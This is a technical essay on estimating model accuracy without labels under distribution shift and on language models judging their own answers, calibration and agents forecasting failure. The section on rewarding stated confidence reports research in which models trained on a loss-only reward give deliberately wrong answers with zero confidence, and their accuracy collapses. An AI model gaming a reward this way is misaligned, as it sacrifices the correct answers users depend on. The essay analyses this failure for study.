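Often the new inputs are available but their labels are not. The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy on them is its average confidence, which is the mean probability it gives to its top label. This equals 1 minus the average self-estimate under zero-one loss, so it is wrong whenever that average is wrong. After the wind changes, the 70% forecaster's average confidence is still 70%, but only 54% of the predictions of rain are right.

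Average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy after a shift, because networks often remain confident on inputs they handle badly. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that for a network classifying digitally corrupted ImageNet photographs, this estimate was off by 24.6 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling on the old data reduced the error to 8.5 points. Another correction, the difference of confidences, estimates accuracy on the new data by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the accuracy on the old data. It works if the network is equally overconfident on the old and new data.

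Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead of averaging their probabilities:

1. Take labelled old examples that the classifier did not train on, and measure its accuracy on them.
2. Give each example a score, either the top probability or the negative entropy of the predicted distribution.
3. Find the threshold at which the share of examples scoring above it equals the accuracy. If the accuracy is 80%, the threshold is the score that 80% of the examples exceed.
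4. Estimate the accuracy on the new inputs as the share that score above the same threshold.

Their comparison covered image and text classifiers from before 2022. These are the average errors in percentage points after temperature scaling, for some of the data sets. (The disagreement column uses the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks differ as the estimated error rate.)

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC with entropy |
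|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, digital corruption | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The paper reports that ATC was generally two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. In the last row, the classes are the same as before but contain kinds of living things absent from training. ATC still did best there, but its error of 11 points is too large for many decisions.

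An artificial problem shows why one threshold can work for many shifts. One feature always indicates the right label, though sometimes only weakly, and a second feature usually agrees with it. The classifier relies on both, so it makes mistakes only when the second feature is misleading and the first is weak. The features also conflict on every input below the threshold. If conflicts become twice as common, the error rate and the share of inputs below the threshold both double, so the estimate stays right. But if the strongest values of the first feature disappear from the new data, ATC can overestimate the accuracy.

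ATC can also fail when average confidence is exactly right. The repaired forecaster's predictions are right on 70% of the old days. To count 70% of those days, the threshold has to include all the west-wind days and, with ties broken at random, 40% of the east-wind days. When east-wind days rise to 90% of all days, ATC estimates an accuracy of $10\%+0.4\times90\%=46\%$, but the true accuracy and the average confidence are both 54%. ATC is useful for correcting a typical fault of neural networks, but it can make the estimate worse for a predictor without that fault.

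### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can't be determined unless the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label given the input in the new data. This is true even with perfect knowledge of the training data and of how common each input is in the new data. Without such assumptions, two cases can match in everything an estimator observes but have different new labels, and therefore different accuracies. Any method must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

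For example, suppose the share of east-wind days rises from 50% to 75%, and nobody has recorded the new weather. There are at least two explanations:

- Only the wind has changed. The chance of rain with each wind is the same as before, so it rains on $0.25\times90\%+0.75\times50\%=60\%$ of days.
- The climate has become drier, while wet days and dry days each keep their old mix of winds. Statisticians call this *label shift*. In the old data, 9/14 of wet days and 1/6 of dry days had a west wind. For 25% of all days to have a west wind now, it must rain on only 17.5% of days.

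A forecaster who predicts rain every day is right 60% of the time in the first case and 17.5% in the second, even though the wind records are the same in both.

Someone who knows that the shift is a covariate shift can calculate the new loss without fixing the forecaster. After the change to 90% east-wind days, weighting the old losses by 0.2 and 1.8 gives the correct figure, $0.5\times0.2\times0.13+0.5\times1.8\times0.29=0.274$. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work on estimating performance relies on strong assumptions about the source of the change, and considers the harder case in which the population changes and the data become faulty at the same time. For instance, a broken wind vane could also make east winds seem more common.

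### Agreement between separately trained models

When two copies of a network have the same design and training data but start from different random numbers, the share of familiar inputs on which they agree is often close to their accuracy, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). The two rates are equal if the true label behaves like the prediction of a third copy, because each copy then agrees with the label as often as with another copy.

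*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement to estimate accuracy when this match fails on new data. For many shifts, plotting different models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the old data gives a straight line. Fitting that line requires labels for the new data, but for neural networks, the agreement between pairs of models often follows nearly the same line and can be measured without labels. Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of old inputs agree on 75% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of old inputs agree on 60% of new ones. On the line through these points, a model with 86% accuracy on the old data has an estimated accuracy of 69% on the new data.

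The paper does not claim that the pattern always holds, but users can check whether the agreements lie on a line before relying on it. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many later uses.

Agreement can't reveal mistakes that all the models make. Two copies of the 70% forecaster both predict rain every day, so they always agree and their estimated accuracy is 100%, but their actual accuracy after the wind changes is 54%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds a similar problem with spurious correlations, where a feature goes with a label in the old data but does not determine it. If most photographs of cows show grass, several networks may learn to recognise the grass and then misclassify the same photographs of cows on a beach. The paper warns that agreement-based estimates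 would systematically overestimate performance here. Shared mistakes may also explain the 17.9-point error on Amazon reviews in the table, because those networks all started from the same pretrained language model.

### What newer comparisons change

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that average confidence is often too high, but is less favourable to ATC. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that average confidence can exceed accuracy when radar echoes change and that ATC can remain substantially biased.

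Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve measures that need no new labels. In one task, they ranked many models by each measure and compared the ranking with the models' true accuracy. The correlations were:

| New data | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, a new collection of similar photographs | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
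| CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides that may show tumours | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The nuclear norm is a single number computed from the whole table of predicted probabilities. It is high when the predictions are confident and spread across all the classes. This helps in estimating accuracy on unfamiliar data because networks often assign too many of those inputs to a few classes. When some classes really are much rarer than others, the nuclear norm becomes less reliable, while average confidence remains closely related to accuracy.

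These results limit the earlier claims for ATC but don't directly contradict them, because correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall. A measure that is always 20 points too high still has a correlation of 1 with true accuracy. The nuclear norm can be used to estimate accuracy only after someone fits a line to data with known accuracy. Deng and colleagues used artificially corrupted images for this.

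Comparisons of estimation error suggest gradual progress. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and estimate performance from how closely the classifier agrees with the combination. The estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method, which also considers how the predictions are spread across classes. Replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, raised the error to 7.32, a larger change than the improvement over the earlier method.

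The gains are larger when classes differ greatly in size. Networks are then often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones, and a single correction for all classes can't fix both. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate correction for each class and combines several confidence scores. It reports 43% less estimation error on real-world classification tasks and over 50% less on segmentation. The method builds on ATC and temperature scaling. It learns its corrections from old labels, and the impossibility result still applies to it.

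### Do learned loss predictors hold up better?

A loss predictor that has learned the expected loss for each wind, 0.29 for east and 0.13 for the other, gives the right average of 0.274 when east-wind days rise to 90%, but the 70% forecaster's self-estimate is wrong. The loss predictor is right because it uses the wind, so correcting the forecasts with the same information works equally well.

In the second town, where the effects of the winds are reversed, the loss predictor does worse than the self-estimate. The true expected losses are 0.29 with a west wind and 0.13 with an east wind, so the loss predictor is off by 0.16 every day and the self-estimate by only 0.08. The advantage of 0.0064 in the first town becomes

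$$0.08^2-0.16^2=-0.0192.$$

Gollakota and colleagues define the advantage on a single distribution, so their theorem does not guarantee that an advantage measured on old data will persist after the distribution shifts. There is also no general reason to expect a learned loss predictor to lose less accuracy than a self-estimate under a shift. That depends on whether what the loss predictor learned about the errors still holds.

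An experiment by Garg and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They fitted a regression to correct the accuracy estimates from the difference of confidences, using labelled images with various shifts but only familiar subgroups. On new subgroups from Living-17, the regression reduced the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, so part of the correction carried over. ATC had an error of 10.2 points without using any labelled examples of a shift. However, the experiment tested estimates of accuracy on whole data sets, and a loss predictor has the harder task of estimating the loss on each input.

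A few new labels can be more informative than any of these methods. After the change to 90% east-wind days, the 70% forecaster's daily loss has a standard deviation of about 0.2. With about 40 randomly chosen days of recorded weather, the gap between the average loss of 0.274 and the self-estimate of 0.21 is two standard errors. The comparison doesn't require knowing what has changed, as long as the labelled days are typical of the new conditions.

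## Language models judging their own answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which gives a self-estimate of its log loss on that token. But someone who asks it a question usually wants to know whether the answer is right. To compute a self-estimate for that, we first have to choose which of the model's distributions to treat as its prediction.

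### Which distribution is the prediction?

Suppose a model would answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" in one of five ways:

| Reply | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 30% | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 20% | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 20% | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 20% | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 10% | Sydney |

The first token has an entropy of 1.37 nats (counting "It's" as one token), and the whole reply has an entropy of 1.56 nats. If we add together the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing, the entropy of the answer is 0.61 nats. The most likely reply has a probability of 30%, so treating every reply as a separate label gives an expected error rate of 70%. Grouping replies by meaning lowers the expected error rate to 30%, because the most likely answer has a probability of 70%.

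The entropy of the reply equals the entropy of the answer plus the average entropy of the wording once the answer is fixed, here 0.61 + 0.95. If the user asks for a single word, the wording term disappears, although the model may be as unsure about the capital as before. The entropy of the reply therefore partly measures variation in wording. The distinction doesn't matter when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test.

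*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the answer distribution by sampling fifty replies to each question. For factual questions, a second language model extracts a short answer from each reply and groups the answers that mean the same. The model's confidence is the largest group's share of the replies, and its self-estimate under zero-one loss is 1 minus that share. If a model gives its top answer 70% of the time, the share in fifty samples will typically differ from 70% by about 6.5 percentage points. Semantic entropy, a related measure that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, is the entropy of the distribution over such groups.

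Sampling fifty replies takes a lot of compute, so many methods instead average the model's certainty over the tokens of a single response. This average also reflects features unrelated to correctness. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models were more certain on digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than on ordinary words. When a word took several tokens, the models were more certain on the later ones than on the first, perhaps because the first token largely determines the rest of the spelling. A response full of formulas can therefore get a higher average than one in prose, regardless of how good the reasoning is. Leaving out the later tokens of words did not consistently make the average a better guide to correctness.

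### Why training on tokens can calibrate answers

A base model is trained only to predict text, by minimising log loss on the next token. This does not obviously ensure that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this may happen anyway by extending the argument that a well-trained network should have no simple way left to lower its loss.

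Take all the questions on which the model's top answer has probability $q$, and let $a$ be the share of them on which that answer is right. Multiply the probability of every reply that gives the top answer by $e^t$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The log loss on the correct reply changes by $\ln(1-q+qe^t)-t$ if that reply gives the top answer, and by $\ln(1-q+qe^t)$ if it doesn't. The average change is

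$$\ln(1-q+qe^t)-a\,t.$$

At $t=0$ the slope of this expression is $q-a$, which doesn't depend on how the replies are worded. A small reweighting in the right direction therefore lowers the loss unless $q$ and $a$ are equal, in which case no reweighting does. The general theorem is that a model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind, chosen according to the confidence, lowers the average log loss. For a model that is 70% confident but only 60% accurate, the best reweighting brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by an average of 0.023 nats per question.

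A language model can't reweight whole replies directly, because it generates them one token at a time. To lower Canberra from 70% to 60% in the example, it has to lower "The" as a first token from 20% to 17.1%, since that opening always leads to Canberra, and raise "Sydney" from 20% to 26.7%. "It's" rises only from 30% to 30.5%, because it can lead to either city. So before writing anything, the network has to predict how likely each opening is to end in each answer, but not which answer is right.

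The theory therefore predicts calibrated answers when the model has learned by minimising log loss and can easily learn, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. Only the equivalence between calibration and the absence of useful reweightings has a full proof. The paper proves weaker versions of the claims that training finds every easy reweighting and that the reweightings are easy when the model can predict its own answers, and otherwise relies on experiments.

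### Base models, post-training and chain of thought

The experiments consisted of more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so a small model that is wrong most of the time can still be well calibrated.

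Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that one cause is direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example replies, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had also gone through preference optimisation, was much worse calibrated. One family of models is limited evidence, but the result fits the theory, because preference optimisation does not minimise a proper loss.

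Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, undermines the second condition. On a hard maths problem, the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. Base models that were calibrated on maths when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose 60% of the sampled chains on every problem reach the right answer and the rest reach different wrong ones. The most common answer is then always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. Post-trained models with chain of thought were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

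Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the second condition. They added small modules to Qwen2.5 base models and trained the modules to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The worse a module predicted this distribution, the worse the model's calibration tended to be. The test doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could run it on unlabeled questions.

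All these measurements cover only the top answer, so they can be used to estimate the error rate but not the answer entropy. Most people use post-trained models, so the good results for base models are weak evidence about the answers people get.

### Does falling entropy mean progress?

When a model uses chain of thought, we can track its uncertainty about the answer by sampling several endings after each step and computing the entropy of the answers they reach. Many methods treat a fall in this entropy as progress and use it to decide whether to continue or stop a chain. But entropy falls by the same amount when the probability of a wrong answer rises from 50% to 90% as when the probability of the right answer does.

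*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) states that such methods need the log probability of the right answer to rise, on average, over the steps that reduce the entropy. Training on text doesn't guarantee this. The paper's theorem shows that such training can make reasoning steps informative about the model's own final answer, which may be wrong.

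Testing the condition at every step would take too much computation, so they measured a correlation along each chain, between the answer entropy and minus the log probability of the right answer. A value near 1 means that the two fall together. These are the averages for some of the sixteen models:

| Model | Training | Grade-school maths | Competition algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
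| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Reasoning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Post-training harmed calibration in the previous experiments but improves the correlation here. The results are compatible because calibration compares confidence with accuracy across many questions, while this correlation is measured within a single chain.

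Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that training on correct reasoning links entropy to correctness, and that the link weakens when problems are too hard for the model. Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause, which is that entropy tends to fall towards the end of a chain as the answer becomes settled, whether the answer is right or wrong. The probability of the right answer rises in chains that end correctly and falls in the rest, so the average correlation should be higher for models that are right more often and for easier problems. Neither explanation fits the distilled DeepSeek-R1 well, because it has the lowest average correlation of all sixteen models on competition algebra although its developers trained it to reason.

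Whether entropy falls steadily may matter more than how far it falls. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, sampled five endings after each reasoning step and separated the chains in which entropy never rose from those in which it rose at least once. On grade-school maths, 93.2% of the chains in which entropy never rose reached the right answer, compared with 81.7% of the others. On 500 competition problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. In a pilot with 300 problems, the total fall in entropy was almost uncorrelated with correctness.

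The pilot and the full run are hard to compare because overall accuracy on the same benchmark was 63% in the pilot and about 90% in the full run. Shorter chains also have fewer chances to show a rise, and in the pilot, ranking answers by chain length alone did about as well over the whole range of coverage. However, Zhao reports that the link with correctness remains after controlling for length.

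A score may show which questions a model tends to get right without showing which of several responses to one question is right. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are right and all ten score 1. For the second, one response is right and all ten score 0. The AUROC over the twenty responses is 0.9, but the score is useless for choosing among the responses to either question.

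Real models show the same tendency. On competition maths and advanced science questions, token certainty distinguished easy questions from hard ones better than it distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones. This held for all five models and all four measures of certainty. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, certainty barely distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones at all. Information about a question's difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness came mostly near the end. Zhou and colleagues therefore used early certainty to set how many responses to sample and late certainty to weight their votes. Compared with a plain majority vote over 256 responses, this method raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and generated 82.4% fewer tokens.

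### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number, and developers can train that number with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it doesn't penalize inaccurate confidence, and the model tends to be overconfident.

Training a model with a proper loss on its stated confidence can make its answers worse, because the model controls the answer as well as the confidence. If the reward is minus the squared loss, a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero, the highest possible. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing. The same happened with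 log loss.

The remedy is to add a reward of 1 for a right answer, provided that the loss doesn't outweigh it. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right and $k$ the weight on the loss. A model that honestly states $p$ expects a reward of

$$p-kH(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the self-estimate. A better answer always pays only if this expression never falls as $p$ rises, which requires $kH'(p)\le 1$. For squared loss, the slope $H'(p)$ is largest at $p=0$, where it equals 1, so $k$ can be at most 1. With $k=1$ the expected reward is $p^2$. With $k=2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative below 50%, so on a hard question the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose with 0% confidence. With log loss and $k=1$, this temptation exists whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. A smaller weight shrinks the range but can't eliminate it, because the slope of log loss has no limit near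 zero.

The accuracies match this calculation. The table is for questions that require combining several documents, some of which the researchers had removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With squared loss, $k=1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With squared loss, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log loss, $k=1$ | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
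| Squared loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With $k=2$, the relative loss of accuracy is greatest on the hard questions, where deliberately answering wrong increases the reward most. How far a model exploits a bad reward also depends on the data. With $k=2$, accuracy barely fell on one set of maths problems but dropped to zero on another.

Tan and colleagues credit the reward with $k=1$ to Mehul Damani and colleagues. That reward produced well-calibrated confidence on one of the maths sets, while rewarding only right answers produced the most overconfident model. Tan and colleagues also construct rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models' stated confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction. All the models were small, with about two to four billion parameters.

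### Does a model know more about its errors than an outsider?

A model trained in this way to state its confidence predicts its own loss with the same network that produces its answers. Sharing the network helps if it contains information about its errors that a separate predictor can't get.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues popularised two ways of getting a language model to estimate whether its answers are correct. For P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is right, and read off the probability of "yes". For P(IK), short for "I know", they train the model to predict from the question alone whether it will answer correctly. They found that language models can often judge whether their own answers are right.

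P(True) and the self-estimate are different quantities. The model in the earlier example answers "Canberra" with 70% probability, but when asked whether "Canberra" is right, its probability of "yes" might be 50% or 95%. The second question is a new input, and nothing in the network forces the two probabilities to match. A predictor that beats P(True) may therefore still do worse than the distribution of sampled answers.

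*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model predicts its own success better than another model can, using MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Llama3-70B, trained to predict from the question whether it would answer correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same prediction about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. More generally, each model predicted the other's success about as well as its own. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did, which the paper attributes to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

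The two percentages show that neither model had a clear lead, but on their own they are weak evidence that either had learned much. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, by the paper's figure, so a predictor that always says "right" would score about as well as either model.

AUROC is more informative than calibration error, because a constant prediction gets only 0.5. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on questions, eight models' responses to them, and whether each response was right. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.807 for Llama's own P(True). Its calibration error was 0.023, compared with 0.219 for P(True).

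The difference in AUROC overstates the value of using another model as the judge, because the outside model received training and P(True) used none. Qwen3-8B trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record reached 0.857, so about 0.03 of the gain came from adding other models' records. The fairest comparison would be with Llama3.1-8B trained to judge its own answers, which was not included. The outside model may also have learned the correct answer in its own training, which would give it extra information, like the hospital that has its patients' histories.

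The predictor with eight records worked well on models that were not in its training data, including larger ones, but less well on new kinds of question. It needed recalibration on about 5% of a new set of questions to match the calibration of a predictor trained on that set. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a predictor learns to judge correctness as a general skill from past results, and that introspection adds little.

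### Questions on which models differ

Models tend to fail on the same questions, and this could hide private knowledge. Suppose an outside model's internal state perfectly predicts that model's own success and nothing else. If the two models are right or wrong together on 80% of questions, that state also predicts the first model's success 80% of the time, even though it contains no information about the first model itself.

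In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to remove this effect. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's internal representation of the question, and others used other models' representations. On the full test sets, the target's own representation had no consistent advantage. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

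They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside model:

| Target model | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | Mintaka (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
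| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

On factual questions, most targets had a small advantage over the outside probes. The advantage was absent in the early layers of the network and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model retrieves a particular fact. Models differ in which facts they can recall, so an outside probe has trouble predicting which ones the target will miss. The targets had no advantage on maths, and on a second, easier set of maths problems the outside probes mostly did better. The difficulty of a maths problem may depend mostly on the problem itself, which would allow any model to detect it.

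These results qualify the conclusion of Xiao and colleagues but hardly change its practical implications. The reported gains imply that for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the best outside probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53, so even Gemma's own did little better than chance. Picking out questions on which two models will differ in correctness also requires already having the right answers. This selection puts outside probes at a disadvantage, because a probe that relies on signs of the outside model's own success will be misled on exactly those questions. The gap is therefore evidence that model-specific information exists, but it doesn't measure how much that information would help on ordinary questions.

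A model may also have a useful internal signal and fail to act on it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a preliminary report on the forum LessWrong, tests this with a game. The model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and the goal is to maximise the number the team gets right. The models ranged from Claude 3 to the GPT-4.1 generation, and most were more likely to pass on questions they had earlier got wrong than on those they had got right. The correlation between answering a question and having earlier got it right was never above 0.32, and some of that correlation may come from surface cues, such as the length of the question.

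### Agents that forecast failure

An agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, for example by searching a shop and buying an item. Its probabilities over actions do not forecast success, because success also depends on the environment. An agent can assign 99% probability to opening the next drawer and still have little chance of finding the keys. Forecasting success therefore requires an additional output.

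Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to output at every step the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward included a score, such as minus the squared loss, that compared this probability with the final outcome. Other recent methods score confidence in the current answer or step, but a long task often has many acceptable next steps, so it may be unclear whether any one step is correct.

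In the first experiments, the model trained on recordings of earlier attempts in three text-based environments. This table gives the AUROC for predicting the outcome from a single step:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
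| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The last column shows how easy it is to overrate such a forecast. Successful attempts end early, while failed ones can run to the limit, so most late steps belong to failures. A formula based only on the step number and the length of the output beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. With the influence of both removed, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so it contained some information beyond step number and output length.

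Before training, low token entropy predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did in all three environments. Training cut average entropy to about a sixth of its earlier value, and low entropy then predicted success worse than chance on TextWorld (AUROC 0.399) and WebShop (0.430). A self-estimate that works for one version of a model can therefore mislead after further training, even if that training improves another estimate.

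In later experiments, the agent trained while acting in ALFWorld, where it completed about 20% of its attempts. The calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward. Much of this drop came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so a constant forecast of 5.7% would have almost no calibration error and a squared loss of 0.054. The trained agents had squared losses of 0.044 to 0.054, so at worst they only matched the constant forecast.

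The first three steps give a better test, because the step number is almost uninformative that early. On those steps, training raised the AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. The success rate on the tasks hardly changed.

As with token certainty, the gain came mostly from better distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. When the agent tried the same household task several times, training did not detectably improve its forecasts of which attempts would succeed. But training did help the agent recognise difficult tasks sooner. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, the AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

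This earlier recognition did not improve the choice of which tasks to attempt. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, it succeeded at 35% to 36% of them after training and 36% before. An operator who wants to hand difficult tasks to a person could wait a few steps and use the untrained agent's confidence, with about the same results.

Deciding whether to abandon an attempt requires a forecast that separates likely successes from likely failures among attempts at the same task. Hathidara found some sign of this in TextWorld, where the AUROC within tasks rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but did not rise over the full attempt. Each version of the agent in ALFWorld came from a single training run, and the agent succeeded too rarely in live tests on WebShop to give a clear result.
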